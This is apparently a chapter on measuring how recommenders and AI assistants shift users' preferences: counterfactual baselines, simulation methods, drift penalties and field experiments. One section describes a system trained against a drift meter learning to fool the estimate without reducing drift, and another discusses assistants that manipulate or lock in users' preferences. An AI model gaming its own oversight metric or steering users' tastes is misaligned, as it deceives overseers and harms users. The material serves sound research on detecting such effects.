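Carroll and colleagues (2024) define a policy as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that the person's preferences could take, compared with a policy that does nothing. For an assistant, doing nothing could mean staying silent. Doing nothing is harder to define for a feed, because a user who finds an empty screen will go and look at something else.

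### One user, five alternatives

The user from the first section starts with a taste for political content of 0.30. A personalised feed shows items at 0.90, and each exposure closes 0.002 of the gap between the user's taste and the items. In this example, the user has also started a job where colleagues talk about politics. Between exposures, the job closes 0.001 of the gap between the user's taste and 0.60. After 300 exposures, the user's taste has reached 0.60. The table shows what it would have been under each alternative, using the same rules.

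| Alternative | Average content shown | Taste at the end | Induced drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial taste, unchanged | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No system | None | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Random recommendations | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Chronological feed | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Older recommender | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The largest figure is more than seven times the smallest, although the user's history is the same in every row.

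The initial taste is the only one of these baselines that a researcher can measure directly. Using it as the baseline attributes the total change to the feed, including the 0.08 that the job would have caused anyway.

Most people who ask whether a feed has changed them probably mean compared with "no system". In the table, the user without a system does nothing with the time saved, but a real person would watch television or open another app, and would still hear from friends who use the feed. Someone without an AI assistant might ask a colleague or use a search engine. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor, who would also change what a student cares about.

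Random recommendations remove the system's choice of items but keep its catalogue. If the catalogue averaged 0.70 instead of 0.50, the random feed would have taken the user to 0.52, and the induced drift would be 0.08 instead of 0.16. A company could halve the induced drift just by stocking more political content. A random feed also differs from life outside a platform, where people find things through friends, habit and curiosity. Many would soon abandon a feed that ignored all of these.

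One possible baseline is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. It is a realistic alternative because platforms can offer one. However, the recommender may have suggested many of those accounts, so the baseline may already contain some of the recommender's influence.

A company deciding whether to release an update would naturally compare it with an older recommender. The small difference of 0.04 doesn't mean that the new system has little effect, because both systems push taste the same way. Comparing each version only with the one before has the same fault as a rolling reference, because ten updates could each add a little drift without any of them looking alarming.

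The estimated effect of Netflix's recommender depends on the baseline it is compared with. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million US users and about 7,000 titles, then used it to simulate replacing the current recommender. Engagement, the chance that a user watches anything in a given period, would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with a list of the most popular titles, and by only 4% with matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used about ten years earlier.

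A five-week experiment tested the model on about a million users in each of eight groups, making some kinds of title more prominent and others less prominent. The model's predictions of which titles would gain or lose viewers correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes. The simulated users keep the trust in recommendations they learned from the present system, so the true losses would probably be larger. These figures measure what people watch, not what they like, but they show that the same system accounts for 16%, 12% or 4% of engagement depending on what would replace it.

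The best baseline depends on the decision. A user thinking of quitting needs to compare their current taste with what it would have been without the system, while a regulator thinking of requiring a chronological option needs to compare users' tastes with what they would have been under that feed. Whoever measures the drift should name the baseline before seeing any results, since otherwise they could pick the most convenient of five numbers.

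### Estimating a path that nobody took

A user's taste under the alternative is never observed, so somebody has to estimate it. The most developed method for recommenders comes from Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 paper. They treat the user as having an internal state, $z_t$, which contains the current taste, $u_t$, and anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects to see next. At each step the system shows a slate, $s_t$, the user picks an item, $x_t$, and the internal state changes with probability

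$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$$

The platform can observe the slates and the choices but not the state. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random, with probabilities that depend on its current value. Here those probabilities also depend on the slate, which is how the recommender influences taste.

If the platform knew the rules of change, it could calculate the probability of every possible taste exactly. Since it doesn't know them, the method trains a neural network on past slates and choices. The network reads a user's history and produces a belief, which is a probability for each taste that the user might have next. A choice model, of the kind described earlier, then converts the belief into a prediction about the next slate:

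$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\; P(u \mid \text{history})$$

Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices users actually made. The training data don't include anyone's taste, but the network learns to produce beliefs about taste because it computes every prediction from such a belief.

The trained network can then simulate a policy that the platform has never used:

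1. From the user's real history, the network estimates the next taste.
2. The new policy chooses a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they had happened, and returns to the first step.

Repeating this many times and averaging the results gives an expected path for the user's taste.

A simulation of this kind starts from the user's present taste, so it shows what would happen if the platform changed its policy today. Measuring induced drift requires starting from the user's initial taste, because the old policy may already have changed the present one. Carroll and colleagues train a second network to estimate that initial taste from the user's later choices. A third network starts from the estimate and simulates how the user's taste would have developed under the alternative policy.

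Each stage adds uncertainty. The second network recovers only the initial taste, not the rest of the internal state. Different tastes can still predict the same choices. The new policy may also produce histories unlike any in the training data, where a network's predictions are least reliable. On a real platform, nobody could check the result for an individual, because no user lives through both the actual history and the alternative one.

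### Safe shifts

Estimating how preferences would change under a new policy doesn't show whether those changes are acceptable. To judge that, Carroll and colleagues list a few changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far a policy departs from them. They don't try to define a bad change.

Their first safe shift, which they describe as very crude, is no change from the initial taste. Their second is the "natural preference shift", ideally the path a user's tastes would take if the user knew about all the available content and could choose from it freely. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute the path under random recommendations, whose slates have the same mix as the whole catalogue.

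The distance from a safe shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item that the user picks under policy $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the taste that the user has by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the taste that they would have had under the safe shift. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the possible paths. If a user values an item at 0.70, but would have valued the same item at 0.45 after a period of random recommendations, that step adds 0.25. A large total means that the user now enjoys things that they would not otherwise have enjoyed.

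$D$ is negative when the chosen items suit the safe taste better than the actual one, so it isn't strictly a distance. It also leaves out any change in taste that doesn't affect the value of the chosen items. For example, if a feed shows only politics and the user gradually loses interest in music, that loss doesn't affect $D$.

Safe shifts can't cover every harmless change. A listener who discovers opera through good recommendations departs from both references, and this raises $D$ as any other departure would. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some safe policies, so they treat a large $D$ as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. $D$ can also miss harm. Kanwal and Tran note that comparing people with what would have happened without intervention isn't enough when that path already involves harm, as with addiction. A system that helped someone stop wanting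 to gamble would benefit them by moving them far from the natural path.

### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. They used 7,500 of the 10,000 ten-choice histories mentioned earlier for training and the rest for checking. They then compared what they call myopic recommenders, which maximised only the value of the next choice, with recommenders that used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over a long horizon. They trained each kind with and without a penalty for departing from the two safe shifts.

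The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users. Engagement is the value of the chosen items, measured by the user's taste at the time. The next two columns give the value of the same items measured by the user's initial taste and by the taste that random recommendations would have produced.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial taste | By natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
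| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training scored higher than myopic training on engagement (7.49 versus 5.71) but lower on the sum (6.33 versus 9.69). By the end, users of the long-horizon recommender were enjoying items that, on average, they would have disliked if they had received random recommendations. Subtracting the natural-taste column from engagement gives $D$, which is 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender and 3.70 for the myopic one. The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's $D$ to 0.71 but also reduced its engagement by about 30%.

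The penalised long-horizon recommender scored 16.05, but the penalised systems were trained to maximise exactly this sum. The high score therefore shows that the training worked, not that the sum measures what is good for users. The reversal between the first two rows is more useful, because it shows that a company looking only at engagement would have chosen the recommender that changed its users' preferences most.

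These results depend on the simulated world. Tastes and items were represented as directions on a circle, and users' tastes began near 130 degrees. At each step, users tended to adopt more "convenient" tastes, which the feed they expected would satisfy better, while still giving weight to their current ones. They expected the next feed to be an exaggerated version of the present one, and they always picked an item. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, which made those regions more rewarding for a recommender.

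Carroll and colleagues designed this simulation so that a long-horizon system could gain from shifting users' tastes, and they say that not every real setting will be like that. The simulation therefore can't show how far real recommenders shift real tastes. Even with the random recommender, users drifted towards 80 degrees, while the long-horizon one drove them towards 270. The "natural" path was partly a product of the rule about convenient tastes and an evenly mixed feed.

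The test also favored the method. In half of the histories, the recommender showed an even mix of the whole catalogue 80% of the time, which is almost the same as the random baseline. Few real platforms would have so much data from a policy close to the one they wanted to simulate.

Other simulations assume that users' tastes are fixed. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, studies how popularity bias and fairness develop as a recommender learns from its own effects. Its simulated users pick at random from the top 30 recommendations and give ratings that average 4. This is reasonable for questions about the system, but a simulation with such users cannot produce preference drift, however long it runs. Before interpreting a simulated result about drift, it helps to find the part of the model that allows taste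 to change.

### Drift scores and influence budgets

*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) proposes two scores for a chosen category of content, such as harmful videos. The simpler one, Delta Target Consumption, is the category's share of everything the user has consumed by the end, minus its share at the start. If 2 of a user's first 20 items and 30 of the next 100 were harmful, the share rises from 10% to 26.7%, and the score is 16.7 percentage points.

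The Algorithmic Drift Score describes where the user's path tends to lead. The simulation counts how often the user moves from each item to each other item, and turns the counts into a network of probabilities. With two categories, harmful ($h$) and neutral ($n$), the score is

$$\text{ADS} = P(h \mid h)\,P(h \mid n) - P(n \mid n)\,P(n \mid h)$$

where $P(h \mid n)$ is the probability that a random walk through the network ends on a harmful item if it starts on a neutral one. Since every walk ends in one category or the other, this simplifies to $P(h \mid h) + P(h \mid n) - 1$. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the score is −0.1. It runs from −1, where every path ends in neutral content, to 1, where every path ends in harmful content.

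Neither score isolates the recommender's effect, because consumption can change for other reasons and the drift score describes a tendency rather than a change in it. Coppolillo and colleagues therefore run an "organic model" with no recommender, in which users choose from the whole catalogue with imperfect knowledge of the items. The recommender's effect is the difference between the runs with and without it.

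In one simulation of 2,000 users, some consumed mostly harmful content, some mostly neutral content and some a mixture. The recommender drew on similarities between users' histories, so the mixed users linked the other two groups. The recommender's effect grew with the share of mixed users and almost disappeared when the three groups were equal in size. It was also stronger when users relied more on the recommendations.

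Adding random choices, such as accidental clicks, pushed consumption slightly towards the category that a user had mostly avoided, but left the drift score unchanged. The drift score is therefore less sensitive to noise, but neither score measures taste. In this simulation, each user's taste is a fixed set of numbers, and only their history and the recommendations change. Only consumption drifts, which can happen whenever people partly follow recommendations.

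Kanwal and Tran propose limiting drift instead of only scoring it. They write $\theta_t$ for the person's preferences at time $t$ and compare the average expected under the system's policy, $\pi$, with the average expected under a baseline, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is any suitable measure of distance. The policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

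$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

The first limit is a budget, $B$, for the total influence over the whole period. For the user in the first table, the total over 300 exposures is about 39 if the baseline is no system, 27 if it is random recommendations, 17 if it is the chronological feed and 7 if it is the older recommender. The same feed would therefore exceed a budget of 20 under the first two baselines but not under the other two. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or either limit, so a regulator or company would have to choose all three.

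They describe the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at each moment, however slowly the gap arose. The written version is better, because a limit on speed would miss slow drift. In the example, the gap measured against random recommendations never grows by more than 0.0008 per exposure, so a limit of 0.001 per exposure would never take effect, even as the gap approached its final size of 0.27.

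Comparing averages can also miss drift. Suppose a system is equally likely to move someone's taste to 0.10 or 0.90, and the baseline would leave it at 0.50. Both averages are 0.50, so $\Delta$ is zero, although the person is certain to end up far from the baseline. Measuring the distance on each simulated path and then averaging the distances would avoid this.

### Holding people to their past selves

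A penalty on drift can also harm users by favouring tastes they no longer have. The penalised long-horizon recommender's items scored 6.21 when judged by users' initial tastes, but only 5.28 by their current ones.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot keeps evaluating its replies by those preferences, it will go on encouraging the same thoughts, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. Retraining it on his newer preferences may not help, because the chatbot may already have kept him from changing.

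Serving a person's initial preferences can even change those preferences. In another of the paper's examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is now miserable and wants to stop.

Using the natural path as the standard allows for ordinary growth but leaves no room for helping people do better than they would have alone. A stricter rule would forbid any departure from the natural path and let the system please the user only within that limit. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfies this rule is doing nothing. That would defeat the purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

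Tomašev and colleagues calculate what such anchoring costs when circumstances keep changing. They use the model described earlier, but let the values that best suit a person's surroundings move at a steady speed $v$. The person learns from experience at rate $w$. The assistant pulls with strength $\alpha$ and updates its record of the person's values at rate $\lambda$. Eventually the person trails behind by a constant amount:

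$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\; v$$

With the model's default settings, $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and $v = 0.002$, the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant. Raising the assistant's pull to 0.5 increases the lag to 0.24, while updating the record faster reduces it. In simulations of a sudden large change, people with a weak assistant recovered quickly, but those with a strong one stayed far behind and kept using it because it still agreed with them.

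The model scores people by how well their values fit their surroundings, so any lag counts as a loss. That isn't always right. Tomašev and colleagues say that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

A penalty therefore needs a way to distinguish drift a person would reject from drift they would welcome, such as a record of what they endorsed beforehand. Otherwise, weakening the penalty allows more of both.

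### Training a system against its own drift meter

When a company uses an estimate of drift as a penalty in training, the system learns to lower the estimate. It may do this by causing less drift or by finding cases where the estimate is wrong, whichever is easier. Suppose 100 candidate policies would all cause a true drift of 0.20, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate will be about 0.07 on average, although that policy is no better than the rest, and training searches through far more than 100 possibilities.

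A system could also lower $D$ without reversing the drift, even if the estimates contain no error. $D$ counts only the items that a user picks, so a policy can hide the drift by avoiding items on which the user's actual and natural tastes differ.

Carroll and colleagues tested a version of this problem by training recommenders on users simulated by the learned network. They then compared the network's estimate of the sum with the true value.

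| Long-horizon recommender | Estimated sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Trained with the penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The penalised recommender didn't fool the meter, although the meter's estimate was slightly too low. But the recommender had few opportunities to do so, because it could choose from only six kinds of slate. A system that writes its own text has far more ways to exploit a meter's errors.

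The meter failed badly on the recommender trained without the penalty, giving it more than twice its true score. Nearly nine-tenths of the error came from one term, the value of the items judged by natural taste. The network estimated this value at 1.48, meaning that users would have liked the items anyway, but the true value was −1.83, meaning that they would have disliked them. This is probably because the recommender led users into histories unlike those in the training data. The meter still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a company could have used it to choose between them, but not to measure how much drift the worse one was causing, since the meter was least accurate for that one.

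A company can guard against this by keeping a second measure of drift, such as a survey, out of training. If the estimate penalised in training falls while the survey still shows users' tastes moving away from those of a comparison group, the system has probably learned to lower the estimate without reducing the drift. The survey becomes less reliable each time the company uses it to choose between trained versions, because that selection also favours versions whose drift the survey happens to understate.

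## Experiments that trace drift to a system

A survey that compares a system's users with other people can only show induced drift if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Assigning people to the groups at random is the most reliable way to achieve this. New jobs, friendships and ageing then affect both groups about equally, so any difference in taste too large to be due to chance must be the system's effect relative to the policy the other group received. Companies run such experiments constantly, but most of these experiments can't show whether anyone's taste has changed.

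### Why an ordinary A/B test falls short

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the existing version of a product (A) or a changed version (B) and compares what they do. While the test is running, the groups see different things, so a difference in what they do may not reflect a difference in their tastes.

Suppose all users start out like the one in the choice-model example, who values politics at 0.60 and sport at 0.40, with $\beta = 2$. Politics makes up 50% of version A's slate and 80% of version B's. On the first day, politics gets 60% of clicks in the A group and 86% in the B group, although their tastes are identical. If three months of version B raise the taste for politics to 0.70, its share of clicks in the B group rises to 88%, so the change in taste adds only 2 points to the initial 26-point gap. An update that raised politics from 80% to 83% of version B's slate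 would raise that share by the same amount with no change in taste.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe this problem at Google in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to know how the ads on search pages affect people's readiness to click on later ads. These slow effects were often much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the ads, and even slight shifts in the immediate effect, from the season or other updates, could hide them. Statistical corrections didn't work, so the researchers changed the design of the experiments.

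### Giving both groups the same treatment

One of Google's solutions adds a stage to the test:

1. Both groups get version A for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group gets version B, often for months, and the other stays on A.
3. Both groups get version A again.

During the last stage, called the post-period, both groups see the same thing, so any remaining gap must come from their earlier exposure.

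A post-period gives no results until the treatment is over. Google's other solution, the cookie-day comparison, measures the change as it happens. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a browser, and Google's experiments treat each cookie as a user. One group gets version B throughout. Every day, Google also picks a new random group from a large pool of users who normally get version A, and gives them B for that day only. Both groups see B that day, but only the first group has been seeing it for long.

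The table applies both methods to the example. The first figure in each pair is for the group that has used version B for three months, except in the first row, where that group has just started using it.

| Comparison | Politics' share of slate | Clicks on politics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test, first day | 80% and 50% | 86% and 60% | 26 points |
| A/B test, after three months | 80% and 50% | 88% and 60% | 28 points |
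| Post-period | 50% and 50% | 65% and 60% | 5 points |
| Cookie-day comparison | 80% and 80% | 88% and 86% | 2 points |

The same change in taste produces a 5-point gap in one comparison and a 2-point gap in the other, because a slate that is mostly politics leaves less room for clicks to rise. The slate correction described earlier gives the same result for both.

Google used the cookie-day comparison on ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. In each case, users' readiness to click moved towards a new level and settled there. Exponential curves fitted the changes reasonably well:

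$$L(t) = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-rt})$$

Here $L(t)$ is the change after $t$ days, $L_\infty$ is the eventual change, and $r$ is a learning rate that was common to all ten cases. For example, if half of the change took 30 days, a two-week test would measure 28% of it and a 90-day test 88%. A company that knows the rate can therefore estimate the eventual change before it is complete.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that seeing or clicking on poor ads made people less likely to click on later ones, while good ads made them more likely to. The long-term results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, although short tests might have favoured showing more.

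This is strong evidence that past exposure changed behaviour, but the change looks more like learning than a change in taste. Someone who has seen many useless ads expects the next one to be useless too, even if they like useful ads as much as ever. As explained earlier, the shape of the curve can't distinguish between the two. To test whether taste changed, researchers could keep Google's design but replace clicks with one of the measures described earlier, such as ratings of familiar items.

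### Estimates from an ordinary test

A cookie-day comparison needs a large pool of users and changes to the experimentation system. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, developed a method at Microsoft that works with an ordinary A/B test. If $T_t$ and $C_t$ are the average scores of the treated and control groups in period $t$, the estimated effect of past exposure is

$$\hat{\delta}_t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1)$$

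This is a difference-in-differences estimate, the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group. In the example, it is 2 points.

An experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The increase then shrank rapidly each day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people had kept clicking because they expected the old page, and stopped when they learned the button had changed. Their test detected the decline, and Microsoft ended the experiment early.

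The difference-in-differences estimate can also be more precise than the cookie-day estimate. In a version of the cookie-day design that starts a new group in every period, the estimate has variance $2k\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of users, $k$ is the number of groups and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of users' scores. The difference-in-differences estimate has variance $8(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a user's scores in two periods. With 13 groups over 12 periods and a correlation of 0.5, the cookie-day estimate's standard error is about 2.5 times as large.

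However, the estimate treats every change in the gap as a change in the users. If an update raises politics from 80% to 83% of version B's slate, the estimate is 2 points, the same as for a real change in taste. Sadeghi and colleagues say that large seasonal bias is rare in practice, which may be true for a redesigned button. A recommender is a harder case because it continually changes what it shows, often in response to the treatment itself. Google's methods avoid this problem by comparing people who see the same version on the same day.

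*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of people joining a test at different times. On any day, some treated users have had version B for two weeks and others for one day. Each pair of starting dates gives an estimate of the effect of extra exposure, and the method averages these, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In simulations based on two weeks of clicks from 41,768 users, the average width of the 95% confidence interval was 0.38, compared with 0.76 for the cookie-day method and 1.08 for difference-in-differences. The average error in the predicted long-term effect differed less between the three methods, at 0.13, 0.15 and 0.16 respectively.

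Difference-in-differences came last here, probably because it ignores everyone who joins after the first day, but it beat the cookie-day method in Sadeghi and colleagues' own simulation. The simulated users in the 2026 paper also joined at random times. On a real website, the keenest users tend to arrive first, so early and late arrivals may have different tastes before either group sees version B.

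### Long holdouts

In the longest experiments, a company withholds a feature for years from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to one such group, which made up 0.5% of its users in 2022. Facebook assigns people to the group when they open their accounts, so the comparison starts before the site's ads have influenced either group's tastes.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 Facebook users in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the ad-free holdout. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a given sum, and carried out a random selection of the answers. The median amount people required was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The survey was large enough to have an 80% chance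 of detecting a difference of $3.18. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the site.

These results measure how much users value Facebook and don't show whether years of ads changed anyone's tastes. Ads might have made people more interested in shopping, for instance, without changing the price they put on Facebook. A survey of the same size that asked about tastes or values could detect a difference of about 0.03 SD, before allowing for the weights that make the sample representative. The groups also still differed in what they saw at the time of the survey, as in an ordinary A/B test. To remove the effect of current ads, Facebook could briefly show ads to part of the holdout and compare these people with long-exposed users.

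Even then, the experiment would only measure the effect of ads. The holdout group still uses Facebook's ranked feed, so any drift caused by the feed affects both groups. Measuring that drift would require a holdout group that doesn't get the ranked feed.

### Withdrawing an AI assistant

A holdout works best if it starts before people begin using a system, which is increasingly difficult with AI assistants. The alternative is to ask existing users to stop. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' (2026) *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 625 ChatGPT users in the United States agreed to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for fourteen days and 319 for one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses. The one-day group was the control, and its members stopped briefly, rather than not at all, so that the two groups' expectations and dropout rates would be more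 alike.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group, and the difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the break ended. The group also reported meeting more people face to face, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effect wasn't limited to people who used it for company.

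The trial's closest outcome to a direct measure of tastes or values was how much people chose to use AI afterwards. At the follow-up, the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time with AI than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was small and not statistically significant. Reported use may therefore reflect how people saw their habits more than the habits themselves, although the records covered fewer people and only one assistant.

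A withdrawal trial also differs from a holdout because it measures the effect of stopping, which may be much smaller than the effect of having started. In the exposure model from the first section, 300 exposures at ten a day move a user's taste from 0.30 to 0.57. If taste doesn't return to a baseline, it stays at 0.57 during a two-week break, while the taste of a user who continues rises to 0.65. A withdrawal trial would find a difference of 0.08, although the system has moved the second user's taste by 0.35 in total.

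Adding adaptation to the model changes this less than one might expect. If taste returns towards its starting point at the rate used earlier, it falls from 0.51 to 0.46 during the break, while the taste of someone who carries on without a break rises to 0.55. That is a difference of 0.09, compared with a total induced drift of 0.25. Researchers should measure taste both before and after the break, because the final difference between the groups is weak evidence of whether the drift is reversible.

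Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more in people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but the effect didn't depend on daily use. This fits an influence that builds up over time. It is weaker evidence than the main result because account age wasn't randomized, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

### When the recommender changes too

Even when a change in behaviour lasts after an experiment ends, the user's taste may not have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded messages telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. It stopped the boost for each user once one of the videos had appeared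 in their feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The effect on total use disappeared after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

At first sight, this looks like a post-period in which the treated group has acquired a taste for late-night viewing. But the platform had continued to learn from what people watched, so the two groups no longer had the same kind of feed. To separate the platform's part from the users', Luo and colleagues split viewing in each category of video into two factors:

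$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{conversion rate}$$

After the campaign, treated users' feeds contained relatively more videos from categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment. The share of games, for example, was 3.9% higher than in the control group. Conversion rates, the share of recommended videos that people watch, rose slightly in almost every category, but the rises were not clearly related to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform learned from the campaign what these users already liked and then chose better videos for them.

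The evidence supports this explanation but doesn't rule out a change in taste. A higher conversion rate could mean that the platform picked better videos within each category, or that people had become more eager to watch whatever it offered. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games did. Such a small gain is surprising if the platform had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. The experiment's ranking boost did not cover live streams, and live-stream viewing didn't change, which makes a general rise in enthusiasm for the platform less likely.

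The experiment shows a weakness in using post-periods on personalised feeds. Giving both groups the same policy doesn't give them the same content, because what the policy shows depends on each user's history. In the earlier example, a recommender that remembered three months of clicks might still show the treated group 70% politics and the control group 50% after the test. Politics would then get 81% of the treated group's clicks and 60% of the control group's, a gap of 21 points. The gap would be 5 points if the platform cleared both groups' histories and gave everyone the same slate.

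A platform could measure both parts by clearing these records for a random half of each group. Among users with cleared records, the difference between the treated and control groups would measure how far the users themselves had changed. The difference between treated users with and without their old records would measure the effect of the records on what the system recommends. For an AI assistant, the records to clear would be its saved memories and earlier conversations.

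### Dropout, non-compliance and spillovers

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but long experiments lose people. Suppose the 10% of users with the least taste for politics leave a feed that shows too much of it. The average taste for politics among those who remain is then about 0.2 SD higher, although nobody's taste has changed. That difference is several times larger than many effects a study of drift might look for. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses this survivorship bias and a related problem with cookies. People who delete their cookies can return as new users in a different group, while those who never delete them may not be typical.

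In the ChatGPT trial, 85.9% of the fourteen-day group and 74.3% of the control group completed the final survey. Weighting the answers to allow for dropout gave similar results, but weights can only correct for characteristics that the researchers measured. A more cautious approach assumes that anyone who would have finished in the control group would also have finished in the fourteen-day group. The extra finishers then make up 13.5% of the fourteen-day group's answers. Nobody knows which answers are theirs, so the analyst calculates the group's average twice, once without the loneliest 13.5% and once without the least lonely 13.5%. If the scores follow a bell curve, this moves the average down or up by about 0.25 SD. At these extremes, the true effect on loneliness could be anywhere from a fall of 0.35 SD to a rise of 0.15 SD.

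A company usually wants to count dropout as part of a treatment's effect. Simionato and colleagues simulated ads that raised clicks at first, had almost no long-term effect on the people who stayed, and drove others away. Their measure of total future value, which accounts for lost users, showed a clear loss. For a study of taste, it is better to keep surveying everyone originally assigned, including people who have left the platform.

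Non-compliance weakens an experiment in a different way. In the celebrity campaign, only 18.48% of the treated group received a sleep video, and so did 2.26% of the control group. About a third of users never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and for many others the boost wasn't enough to bring a video into their feed. The people who saw the videos were probably heavier late-night viewers to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would mislead. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the whole groups as assigned, and found that late-night use rose by 0.057 SD. Dividing by the difference in exposure gives the average effect on those who saw a video only because of their assignment:

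$$\frac{0.0574}{0.1848 - 0.0226} = 0.35 \text{ SD}$$

This calculation assumes that group assignment affects people only through the exposure. It also requires a clear line between treated and untreated people, which withdrawal trials often lack. Among those who finished the ChatGPT trial, 81.4% of the fourteen-day group and 91.6% of the control group complied fully. Someone who used an assistant once in two weeks counts as non-compliant but probably still used it much less than usual, so dividing by the share who complied fully could exaggerate the effect of withdrawal.

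Spillovers occur when one person's treatment affects someone in the other group. A holdout group's tastes can shift because their friends talk about and share what they see. A recommender can create spillovers even between strangers if the company retrains one model on both groups' data. Luo and colleagues point out that the treated users' response to the sleep videos could have changed the control group's recommendations in the same direction, which would make the measured effect too small. They expect the bias to be limited because only a tenth of users were treated and the campaign altered about 0.25% of those users' daily recommendations.

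With a larger treatment, spillovers could matter much more. If the control group picks up 30% of the effect, an experiment measures only 70% of it and needs about twice as many people to detect it. The company could train a separate model for each group, but a model for a small group has less data and may recommend worse items, which changes the treatment. To limit influence between friends, researchers can assign whole towns or social circles to one version. This requires a larger sample, because people in the same circle tend to resemble each other. With 100 people in each circle and a correlation of 0.05 between their scores, the study needs about six times as many people.

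### From the average to one person

Someone who has come to prefer an AI assistant may wonder whether the assistant caused that preference. An experiment can't answer this directly, but it can narrow the possible answers. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred.

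If people are assigned at random, let $p_1$ be the share with the outcome after the exposure, and $p_0$ the share with it under the alternative. Then

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 70.1% of people who had just talked to an AI about an emotional experience chose AI for future conversations of this kind, compared with 45.5% of people who had talked to a human. So for someone who chose AI after an AI conversation, the chance that they would have chosen a human if they had talked to one instead is between $(0.701 - 0.455)/0.701 = 35\%$ and $0.545/0.701 = 78\%$.

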